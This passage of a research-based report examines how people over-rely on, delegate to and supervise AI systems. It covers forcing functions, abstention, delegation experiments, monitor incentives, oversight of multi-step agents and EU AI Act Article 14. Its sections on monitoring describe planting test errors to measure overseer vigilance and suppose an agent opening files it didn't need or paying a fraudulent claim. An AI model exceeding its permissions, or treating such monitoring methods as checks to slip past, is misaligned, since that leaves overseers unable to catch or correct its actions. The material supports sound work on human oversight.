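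People with the forcing designs accepted significantly less wrong advice than people who only saw explanations. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. But as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* points out, forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice, and the results did not differ significantly from those of people with no AI. People who simply become more cautious also accept less of both kinds of advice, as the clerk did under warning A.

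When users must decide first, how much good advice they reject depends on how firmly they hold to the answer they have entered. People in Berger and colleagues' datasets adopted 34% of the right advice that contradicted their answers and resisted 80% of the wrong advice that did. Suppose deciding first made the insurer's clerk equally reluctant to change her answer. She would avoid 11 of the AI's 20 errors, up from 2, but she would get only 59 of the other 80 claims right, down from 76. Her total would fall from 78 to 70. The insurer would still benefit if accepting wrong advice did more than about twice as much damage as rejecting right advice.

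Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe the 2021 experiment as showing that it helps to make users consider why the AI might be wrong. But the experiment tested designs that held back the AI's advice, so it is not evidence that asking users to do this helps. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises these designs because their explanations still concern only the machine's decision. The clerk would learn why the AI recommends paying, but would get no help weighing the case for an investigation.

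Forcing also works better for some people than for others. In the 2021 experiment, it most helped people high in need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Forcing may therefore be least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, even though they most need prompting to do it.

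*AI Watchdog* also mentions a test of partial solutions, in which the AI showed only some of its work. People relied on wrong answers less than with no explanation, but the complete solution worked better. Holding back part of the reasoning makes users think, but it may hide the step that contains the mistake.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Having users decide first is practical for a yes-or-no claim but not for a long essay, because writing their own version would defeat the purpose of asking the AI. Many AI tools now show the steps they plan to take, and Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about that plan would help people find mistakes.

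The 214 online participants reviewed the AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, which the researchers had prepared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In three of the tasks, the researchers planted a mistake in the plan, such as a missing step, and the draft followed the faulty plan. Participants rated whether the work was ready to use, answered their group's questions, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when a participant's feedback accepted faulty work.

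One group of 45 people chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another group of 50 chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group of 59 did both tasks, and 60 people just clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions group over-relied least and the what-if group most (p = 0.008), with a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, estimated from the reported statistics. But neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no question, so the experiment doesn't establish that a forcing question is better than none. There was also no sign that the assumptions question made people reject sound work. That group did so least often, though the differences weren't significant.

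The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The test treats three judgements by the same person as if they came from three people. The researchers also assigned people to groups in rotation, which should have kept the groups similar in size, but dropouts left 45 in one and 60 in another. If the less careful people left the assumptions group, that alone would have improved its results.

A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, appears to contradict the main result. In this analysis, the accuracy of people's feedback is 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with no question and 58% with the what-if question, exactly the reverse of the unadjusted order. People also do better on faulty plans than on sound ones, while the unadjusted results show the opposite. Swapping right and wrong in the scoring would explain both reversals,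 and the corrected figures would be 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%. Ghosh and colleagues don't mention such an error, so this is only a guess. Even if it is correct, two tests of the difference between the assumptions question and no question disagree (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33).

If the assumptions question does work better, that may be because of the information it gave people rather than how it made them think. GPT-4o had written possible assumptions for each step of each plan, which participants could choose from, while the what-if question followed a fixed template. A question that points to something specific can alert people to a possible mistake, as it did for one person in a separate set of 12 interviews. They had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. When prompted to look for assumptions, they returned to a step and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information missing from the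 source.

Users' opinions were again a poor guide to effectiveness. The group that answered both questions rated them more helpful than either single-question group did, but did not catch significantly more errors. Ghosh and colleagues also say that people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, though the difference wasn't significant.

Unlike in the 2021 experiment, people showed little sign of resenting the extra step. Overall mental workload did not differ significantly between the groups. The 12 people interviewed had tried both questions and the version without any. Six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question, and one preferred no question, saying the what-if question "interrupted my thought process". But they had volunteered for a paid hour of reviewing, and might be less patient with the same question on their twentieth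 document of the day.

### Withholding doubtful advice

When the AI abstains, the clerk cannot accept a wrong recommendation, but she also loses any good advice it would have given. The insurer could have its AI advise on the 60 motor claims, where it makes only 3 of its 20 errors, and abstain on the 40 household claims. Suppose that, for both kinds of claim, the clerk working alone is right on 60% of the claims the AI gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong, and that she treats the motor advice as she did before. The table compares this with showing her the advice on every claim immediately and with the forcing example above.

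| | All advice at once | Clerk decides first | No advice on household claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct where the AI is wrong (of 20) | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Correct where the AI is right (of 80) | 76 | 59 | 68 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 70 | 80 |

Abstention does best here because the AI withholds its advice only where it is weak. If it instead withheld advice on 40 claims chosen at random, the clerk would get 72 right. So abstention, like an alert, depends on the AI's ability to identify its doubtful answers. But if a doubtful answer turns out to be correct, an alert still lets the clerk see it.

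The example also assumes that when the AI withholds its advice on a claim, she decides as she would without an AI. Simulations of abstention usually make the same assumption. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 259 hospital clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any, all or none of the three.

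The clinicians had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six cases, 125 clinicians saw the AI's prediction for every condition, while the remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of its doubtful predictions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden predictions.

For the conditions with doubtful predictions, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. Withholding those predictions restored only part of the lost accuracy. It also led clinicians, especially those who had never used AI in their practice, to leave more conditions untreated than they had without AI.

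When the AI withheld a prediction, the clinicians may have assumed that the condition was absent, although each had confirmed reading that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Or they may have seen a prediction of pneumonia, decided that it explained the patient's breathlessness, and looked less hard for heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues cite evidence that leaving this illness untreated may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily, so the increase in missed treatments could matter more than the partial recovery in accuracy. Their system also hid every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

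### How silence affects the next recommendation

Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. To study this, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, recruited 600 people online and analysed the 455 who passed checks on their attention and their understanding of how the AI would advise them. Participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing retirement savings. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message, and then kept or changed their choice, without ever learning whether they had been right.

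The AI gave one group advice on every task, but showed the other group only the words "No advice available" on two tasks chosen at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two tasks, the AI recommended that everyone switch to a good option, and the researchers measured how often people did. They classed 115 participants as experts based on how highly those participants rated their own financial skills.

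| | Experts, constant advice | Experts, abstaining AI | Others, constant advice | Others, abstaining AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two recommendations accepted | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Last two tasks: right before advice | 65% | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| Last two tasks: right after advice | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |
| Tasks 3–6: right at the end | 85% | 82% | 93% | 84% |
| Reported burden of handling advice (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

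The best-supported finding is that abstention affected experts differently from others (p = 0.016 after adjustment for factors such as confidence and response time). The evidence for each separate change is weaker, as the reported standard errors imply unadjusted p-values of about 0.07 for the rise among experts and 0.20 for the fall among the others. The difference between the groups was also no longer significant with either of two lower cut-offs for expertise on the same scale.

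Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to the effort of reconciling advice with one's own view. When the AI gives advice, a confident user must decide whether to give up an answer she believes in, and she avoids that work when it abstains. A less confident user finds the decision itself hard, so she has more to do without advice. The burden scores in the table fit this account, because they were lower under abstention only among experts.

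The researchers compared how often experts whose first answer was wrong accepted advice before and after the AI first abstained, or the equivalent point in the group that always received advice. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% with constant advice and went from 61% to 67% with the abstaining AI. Abstention therefore seems to have prevented a decline rather than made experts more receptive than they were at the start.

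But reduced burden accounts for little of the effect. In the researchers' analysis, it explains about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose among experts. Participants also rated the burden only after the last task, and those who had ended up agreeing with the AI may have remembered the burden as lighter because they agreed.

The experiment cannot show whether abstention helps people catch errors, because the AI never recommended a bad option. This means that over-reliance could not be measured and d′ cannot be calculated. Experts accepted more of the AI's advice, but they may have become less critical of it rather than better at judging it. Some of the advice they accepted also made no difference to accuracy, because it moved them from one good option to the other.

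The final scores do suggest some benefit for experts. Assuming nobody switched from a good option to a bad one, the abstaining AI's advice corrected about 55% of experts' wrong first answers on the last two tasks, compared with 37% under constant advice. For the other participants, it corrected about 63%, compared with 74% under constant advice. These are estimates of RAIR; RSR is undefined without wrong advice. Comparing only the experts' final accuracy exaggerates the benefit, because 6 of the 9 percentage points between the two groups were already there before they saw the advice.

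The comparison group is a further problem because the advice it received was unusual. On two of tasks 3 to 6, when the abstaining AI might have given no advice, the constantly advising AI recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen a good one. During the first six tasks, it contradicted people about three times, while the abstaining AI did so once. The experts' acceptance of advice may have fallen because the AI repeatedly contradicted good choices. If so, the result would support cutting pointless advice rather than withholding advice in general.

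Wolczynski and colleagues found that, among experts with constant advice, those the AI disagreed with more often did not accept less advice later (p = 0.949). But everyone in that group got the two special recommendations, so the number of disagreements varied mainly because some people made more mistakes for the AI to correct. The test compares people who got more useful corrections with people who got fewer, and therefore can't show the effect of needless disagreements. A third group, given ordinary advice on every task, would have shown it.

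The instructions also differed. People with the abstaining AI read that its advice was "high-confidence, high-value input", although the researchers had chosen at random when it would withhold advice. Experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the AI first withheld it, which suggests that the description alone did not cause the difference. But the description may have shaped how they interpreted the missing advice. An insurer that withheld advice without explanation might get a worse reaction.

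### Which users each design suits

Deciding first requires the clerk to work out every claim, while abstention requires this only for the claims on which the AI withholds advice. In the financial experiment, everyone had to decide first, so abstention saved time only on reading and considering advice. On tasks 3 to 6, this stage took an average of 23 seconds with the abstaining AI and 43 seconds with constant advice. But final accuracy was 83% with the abstaining AI and 91% with constant advice, so people saved about four minutes for each additional wrong decision. An insurer whose errors take an hour to sort out would lose far more time than it saved. However, the experiment was close to the worst case for abstention, because the AI withheld advice at random and all the withheld advice would have been good.

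None of these experiments measured whether people would keep using the system. The poor ratings in the 2021 experiment suggest that users might avoid a forcing step if they could, but Ghosh and colleagues' interviews suggest that they may accept one that helps them organise a review. The financial experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so it shows only whether experts stayed receptive for that long.

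A forcing step makes most sense for people who know enough to produce a useful answer themselves, in work where accepting a wrong recommendation has serious consequences. It also suits learners. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study of novice programmers in which the most effective technique guided them through the reasoning step by step before showing the AI's code. A forcing step would do little for the Los Angeles caseworkers on their hardest questions, where their own answers were hardly better than guesses. Deciding first would add work and might make them cling to a wrong answer.

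Abstention seems better suited to confident, experienced users who have begun to ignore frequent advice. Less confident users depend on the advice more. On tasks 3 to 6, constant advice raised their accuracy by 22 percentage points, while the abstaining AI raised it by only 10. Experts gained almost as much from the abstaining AI (10 points) as from constant advice (11 points). There is also reason for caution with people who are new to AI, because Jabbour and colleagues found that such clinicians were especially likely to leave a condition untreated when the AI withheld its prediction.

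Wolczynski and colleagues suggest using a short questionnaire to decide who gets an AI that can withhold advice. That would identify people who think they are experts, whether or not they are. In their experiment, participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, and the self-rated experts were only slightly more accurate than the others before seeing any advice. A clerk's confidence may determine whether she stays receptive to the AI, but how well she decides the claims it leaves to her depends on her skill. The insurer should therefore check how well she handles household claims alone before letting the AI withhold advice on them.

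## What do people hand over to an AI, and how closely do they watch it afterwards?

So far, the clerk has decided every claim herself, usually after seeing the AI's advice. The insurer could also let her delegate claims to the AI, which would settle them without showing her an answer first. To delegate well, she has to know which claims the AI handles better than she does. In the earlier example, the AI was right on 57 of 60 motor claims and 23 of 40 household claims, while the clerk working alone would get about 36 and 26 right. If she delegates the motor claims and keeps the household claims, about 83 of the 100 decisions will be correct, compared with about 59 if she does the reverse.

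### Delegating the wrong cases

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested how well people make this choice. Online workers classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible answers for each. The AI, an image classifier, got 77 of the 100 right. Some participants could press a button to delegate an image to it. They knew its overall accuracy but never saw its answers, and they earned five cents for every correct classification, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

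The researchers also worked out what would happen if the AI did the delegating. It kept an image if its confidence score was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, a participant's answer counted.

| Arrangement | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI can delegate to people | 87.0% |
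| Best possible division of the images | 89.9% |

Being able to delegate helped people only a little compared with working alone, and the difference was not significant. They would have scored 77% by delegating everything. The AI came close to the best possible result, although its human partners were less accurate.

Participants' choices about when to delegate made sense only on easier images, where they delegated less as the images got easier. According to the researchers' regression, they delegated about 18% of the time when 70% of people could classify the image correctly, and about 2% of the time when everyone could. On harder images, the rate hardly changed with difficulty. It was about 17% when 20% of people could classify the image correctly, and about 19% when 60% could.

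A second experiment, with 453 participants, tested whether people merely lacked a good rule for delegating. Participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate every image they rated below 4, and for another group the software did this automatically. The share of images delegated rose from 13% to about 34% in both groups, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and to 77.5% with automatic delegation. Only the increase with automatic delegation was significant, and neither group did significantly better than the AI alone.

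Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to use the AI but lacked metaknowledge, meaning knowledge of what they do and don't know. People's average certainty about a harder image was unrelated to how many of them could classify it.

People's certainty was informative overall, however. Those who kept an image were right 43% of the time when least certain and 87% when most certain. Delegating the doubtful images may also have helped so little because those images were hard for the AI too. If people in the automatic group were right on 87% of the images they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of those it received, though this estimate is rough because the 87% comes from a different group. A clerk who delegates the claims she finds hardest may be sending the AI the ones it handles worst.

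Seeing the correct answers didn't improve people's choices. In a third experiment, 289 people either received no feedback or saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each image. Both groups delegated about 12% of the images and got just over half right. Participants in this experiment performed much worse than those in the earlier ones, so the result is weaker evidence about people who are trying hard.

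An AI that delegates uses its confidence scores to decide which cases to pass to a person. In the first experiment, the AI's average confidence was 76.9%, close to its accuracy of 77%. The scores remained useful when the researchers blurred the images. The AI's accuracy then fell to 54% and people's was 48%, but having the AI delegate the images it was unsure about would have raised accuracy to about 63%. An AI with inflated confidence would keep cases it should pass on. Letting the AI delegate also takes the choice away from the user, which some professionals would reject even if it improved the results.

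### Blind delegation and visible answers

Researchers seldom observe the same people both delegating to an AI before seeing its answer and judging answers they can see. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of decision at two trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose their AI teammates from 16 systems. The researchers recorded 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 decisions about visible answers.

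In one part of the game, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it. A wrong answer lost the team points and barred the whole team from trying that question again. Teams could mute an AI before a question, which stopped it from answering for the rest of the game. Leaving it unmuted was a way of delegating, because it would answer without consulting anyone. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

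The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs at times than they would have by leaving them on, and that they captured 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting would have gained. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily.

It is less clear whether teams trusted their AIs for too long or gave up on them too soon. Gor and colleagues report that 73% of mutings came later than the ideal moment and 18% came earlier, by an average of 9.8 questions, but also that the average muting was 3.4 questions too early. These figures are inconsistent, because the early mutings could make the average at most about 1.8 questions too early (0.18 × 9.8), and the late ones would reduce that.

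In the other part of the game, teams agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer that counted. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final ones 82%, compared with 59% for an AI picked at random. Teams rarely went wrong in using the advice. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a right AI answer.

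These rates are far lower than those of the caseworkers or the people who judged hotel reviews. One reason is that the players often knew when they didn't know the answer. In about half of the cases they had no answer or little confidence in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. It's easier to notice that you can't name a composer than that you've mistaken one breed of dog for another. The 1.7% also includes cases where the AIs supported the team's right answer, so the team had no reason to switch.

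The players were much less reliable when an AI made the same mistake as they did. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. The confidence scores were little help in such disagreements, as teams that relied on them were right only 52% of the time. Different developers had built the AIs, so 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

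Players also judged explanations partly by the wrong features. They favoured explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, but the best predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent. Of the leading features, only the use of evidence from the question predicted both correctness and the players' choices.

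The teams did improve with practice. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. This suggests that the insurer should show the clerk the AI's answers on a type of claim, and whether they were right, before asking her to delegate claims of that type. But the tournaments had no comparison group, so they can't show whether this experience would make her better at delegating.

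### How errors in one task affect another

An AI that handles several kinds of work can be good at some and bad at others. If the clerk learns that it is poor at household claims, she should still delegate motor claims to it, provided its record on those is good. Economists call a version of this principle choice independence, which requires that a preference between two options in one task not change because of something irrelevant in another.

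*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested the principle on 611 people, who predicted how much water two invented crops would need. Participants got a hint about which weather measurements mattered for the easy crop, but had to work this out themselves for the hard one. They saw the AI's results on both crops in 20 example rounds and 10 practice rounds, then made 10 predictions for each crop and chose whether to let the AI's prediction replace their own.

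Some participants had an AI that made the best possible predictions for both crops. Others had an AI that predicted just as well for one crop but made large errors on the other. The true amount of water also varied at random, slightly in every round in one version of the experiment and greatly in a few rounds in the other.

| Share of predictions delegated to an excellent AI | AI also excellent on the other crop | AI poor on the other crop |
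|---|---|---|
| Easy crop, frequent small variation | 46% | 35% |
| Easy crop, rare large variation | 52% | 41% |
| Hard crop, frequent small variation | 78% | 73% |
| Hard crop, rare large variation | 71% | 82% |

The AI's failures on the other crop reduced delegation on the easy crop by 11 percentage points in both versions. Delegating less was a mistake for most people, since their own predictions were off by 8 or 9 units on average and the AI's by about 2.5. They had already seen 30 of the AI's predictions for the easy crop, so its failures on the other should have changed their view of its accuracy there very little. If they had known little about the AI, an error on one crop could reasonably have raised doubts about the other.

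The results for the hard crop don't follow the same pattern. The fall from 78% to 73% was not significant, but the rise from 71% to 82% was. Participants in the second case may have seen the AI as a specialist, because they rated its overall reliability lower but had more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop. Erlei and colleagues did not expect the rise, and it appeared in only one version, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a system around it.

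People may also carry their expectations of an AI from one task to the next. In Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju's *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people did three tasks in random order: checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. They chose ten times in each task whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. The same simulated AI was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the trips and 90% of the picture questions. After every decision, participants saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

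People carried over part of their view of the AI from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher than another person's at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. This correlation could partly reflect that some people are more optimistic about AI in general. But the AI's true accuracy in one task also predicted people's expectations in the next, as long as the analysis left out their own estimates. General optimism can't explain that, because the tasks came in random order.

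Participants were also slow to correct their estimates. Biswas and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule, which determines how far a belief should move after each result:

change in belief = (result − current belief) ÷ (weight of earlier belief + number of results seen)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the clerk expects the AI to be right 80% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen nine cases. If the first new case is an error, her estimate should fall by 0.8 ÷ 10, or 8 percentage points, to 72%. Participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the rule prescribed, so hers would fall only to 76%. Slow updating prolongs the effect of a wrong first impression, whether it came from a previous task or from an advertisement.

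These beliefs influenced what people delegated. Raising someone's belief in the AI by 10 points multiplied their odds of delegating by an estimated 1.2, while a 10-point rise in self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.86. Someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would delegate about 55% of the time with the added belief in the AI, or 46% with the added self-confidence.

An alert that exposes an AI's mistake on a household claim could therefore make the clerk delegate fewer motor claims, even if it helps her with household claims. Neither experiment tested alerts. Someone evaluating alerts would need to measure delegation on every type of claim the AI handles, including types that never trigger one.

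### What information about quality changes

Users increasingly have to decide which AI system to use, as well as whether to use one. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) simulated this choice with 330 people. The title refers to an economic theory about markets, such as the used-car market, where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons").

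Participants made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, a set that changed every time. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were poor, depending on the group.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for the third of poor systems that had done well in testing but would not work on new cases. Every system with a low label was therefore poor, but so were some with a high label. The table shows the chance of a correct decision implied by these numbers, and how people behaved.

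| | 3 of 10 systems poor | 6 of 10 poor | 9 of 10 poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct if the user picks any system | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| Correct if the user picks a system labelled high | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Decisions delegated, with and without labels combined | 60% | 48% | 33% |
| Extra correct decisions in ten with labels | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (not significant) |

Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people would get about 55% right on their own. At that accuracy, people should always delegate when three systems are poor and never when nine are, unless they can identify the good one. Participants delegated more when fewer systems were poor, but the difference was much too small. They kept 40% of the decisions when delegating was clearly better and delegated a third when it was clearly worse.

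The labels didn't significantly change how often people delegated. Rates were similar even with six poor systems, where a label should have turned delegation from a bad choice into a good one. People did better with labels because they chose better systems when they delegated.

Another group of 30 people had complete information, so they could see exactly which of their ten systems was good. The other nine were poor. The good system was right 90% of the time, and people almost always picked it when they delegated, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They got about 5 fewer answers right out of 30 than they would have by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may overrate their own judgement, want to keep control or distrust AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, but they didn't test these explanations.

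Telling users how good an AI is can help them avoid a bad one, but they may still use a good one too little. The participants had only a small bonus at stake and couldn't get to know any system, so employees who use the same AI every day may respond differently. Even so, publishing accuracy figures may not lead an insurer's clerks to delegate the right number of claims.

### Keeping the power to correct

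People are more willing to hand over a decision if they can still change it. In an online experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose between predictions from an algorithm and from another participant who was equally accurate. Some had to accept the prediction they chose, while others could monitor and adjust it. Participants preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and this preference rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the prediction.

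When adjusting the recommendations, participants stayed closer to the algorithm's predictions than to the human ones, and they were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Sele and Chugunova conclude that keeping a human in the loop increased use of the algorithm but made the decisions less accurate.

Sele and Chugunova's result seems to conflict with the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who could adjust a model's forecasts used it more and got better results. The difference is explained by what people used when they rejected the model. In the Dietvorst experiments, they relied on their own, worse forecasts, so anything that increased use of the model improved accuracy. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative was as good as the algorithm, so greater use did not in itself improve accuracy, and the result depended on how well people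 corrected the predictions.

In real institutions, people who monitor an AI may rarely correct it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its assessment and press one button to confirm it or another to modify it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the people it classifies as likely to reoffend go on to do so.

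As with permission prompts, such a high rate of agreement may be justified, since even an 18% chance of a serious crime might warrant a warning. But there is no way to tell, because staff don't record their own judgement before seeing the system's. If they changed 32 assessments in 1,000, they could have corrected the 32 worst errors or made 32 arbitrary changes. An organisation that counts a confirmed recommendation as a human decision doesn't learn whether anyone examined the case.

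### Paying someone to look for rare errors

Even a capable monitor needs a reason to keep looking. Suppose the clerk has delegated some claims to the AI and the insurer pays her a bonus B for each error she catches. Let c be the cost to her of checking a claim, p the chance that the claim contains an error, and q the chance that her check finds it. She can expect to earn p × q × B by checking, so it is worth her while only if

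B ≥ c ÷ (p × q)

Suppose she values the effort of a check at €1 and finds 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong on 20% of claims, the bonus for each error caught must be at least €6.25 to make up for her effort. If a better AI is wrong on only 2%, the bonus must be ten times as large, at least €62.50.

The average bonus per check is the same in both cases, since the clerk earns the larger amount a tenth as often. But her income is less predictable with the better AI, because she has about a one in five chance of checking 100 claims and earning no bonus. A bonus of €62.50 also gives her a strong reason to report errors that aren't there, so the insurer would have to verify what she reports.

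The insurer might prefer to reward the clerk for each claim that turns out to have been settled correctly. This makes vigilance much more expensive, because a clerk who checks nothing still gets the reward whenever the AI is right. Checking adds only p × q to her chance of getting it, so the minimum reward is the same as before, but the insurer now pays it on nearly every claim. This costs about €6 per claim with the weaker AI and about €62 with the better one.

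In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon model a firm that has to pay a worker to look out for an AI's failures. They find that motivating the worker becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable, so better AI can make human monitoring unaffordable while the remaining errors are still serious. This problem is separate from the reduced effort that Dell'Acqua's model predicts, because it concerns what the employer would have to spend to reverse that reduction.

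According to the simple formula, giving the monitor more errors to find should also help. Suppose the better AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 claims, and the insurer secretly adds 100 test claims with known errors. The clerk now faces 120 errors in 1,100 claims, or about 11%, and the minimum bonus falls from €62.50 to about €11.50. She has to check 100 more claims, but the tests would also measure how many errors she catches. Anthropic measured this by planting dangerous commands among its permission prompts. The tests work only if she can't recognise them, and they would train her to look for the wrong things if they didn't resemble the AI's real mistakes.

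Besides working for bonuses, professionals may check carefully out of pride, duty or fear of blame. These other motives can be strong, but they don't necessarily grow as errors become rarer, and a monitor who has checked hundreds of correct claims has seen little evidence that her checks achieve anything.

### Watching an agent over many steps

An AI agent, such as one that writes software or processes a claim from start to finish, takes many actions in a row. Its user has to decide whether to check each action or wait for the result. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of error. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

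The formula for the bonus shows why users may neglect the individual steps. If a check finds 80% of errors, checking a single step is worthwhile only if the reward for catching an error is at least 125 times the effort of the check. For the finished job, the reward needs to be only about 3 times the effort. Even if reviewing the whole job takes 20 times as much effort as reviewing one step, the reward needed is only about half as large as for a single step. This fits the users in *Looks Fine to Me* who cared only whether the final result worked.

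Waiting for the result is reasonable if the user can still undo what the agent has done. If it paid a fraudulent claim at step 12, a review after step 50 comes too late. The user also can't tell from a good result whether the agent did something she would have forbidden, such as opening files it didn't need.

Usage data suggest that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% among newer users.

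Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, because a user who approves every action can refuse the next one and so has less need to interrupt. Experience may also teach people to recognize mistakes, as the trivia players got better at choosing between two AIs.

The figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors. They may interrupt because they have thought of a better approach or given the agent harder work. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent, leaving a more trusting group of experienced users. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions went ahead uninterrupted. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors at known points in long tasks and record whether users noticed them in time to prevent the damage.

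This style of supervision also relies on the user watching at the right moment, because without permission prompts the agent keeps working whether or not she is looking. The number of interruptions should therefore be interpreted alongside how much of the agent's work she watched.

### What the law asks of human overseers

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

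Under the article, overseers must be in a position to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capabilities and limitations and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
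- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

For certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

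These provisions mostly concern what overseers are able to do. Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch, and it doesn't explicitly require anyone to test whether they catch any. Sele and Chugunova's participants could correct bad recommendations but were least likely to correct the worst ones. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard if it comes only from a general warning. The duty to provide support could matter more if regulators take it to include enough time to examine each case.

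The requirements don't apply yet. High-risk systems were originally due to comply from August 2026, or from August 2027 if they are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these deadlines, as the National Law Review reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

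A tool like RisCanvi would probably fall under the first date, since the list includes systems that help authorities assess the risk of reoffending. The insurer's claims adviser might not be covered, because for insurance the list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but not decisions on motor or household claims.
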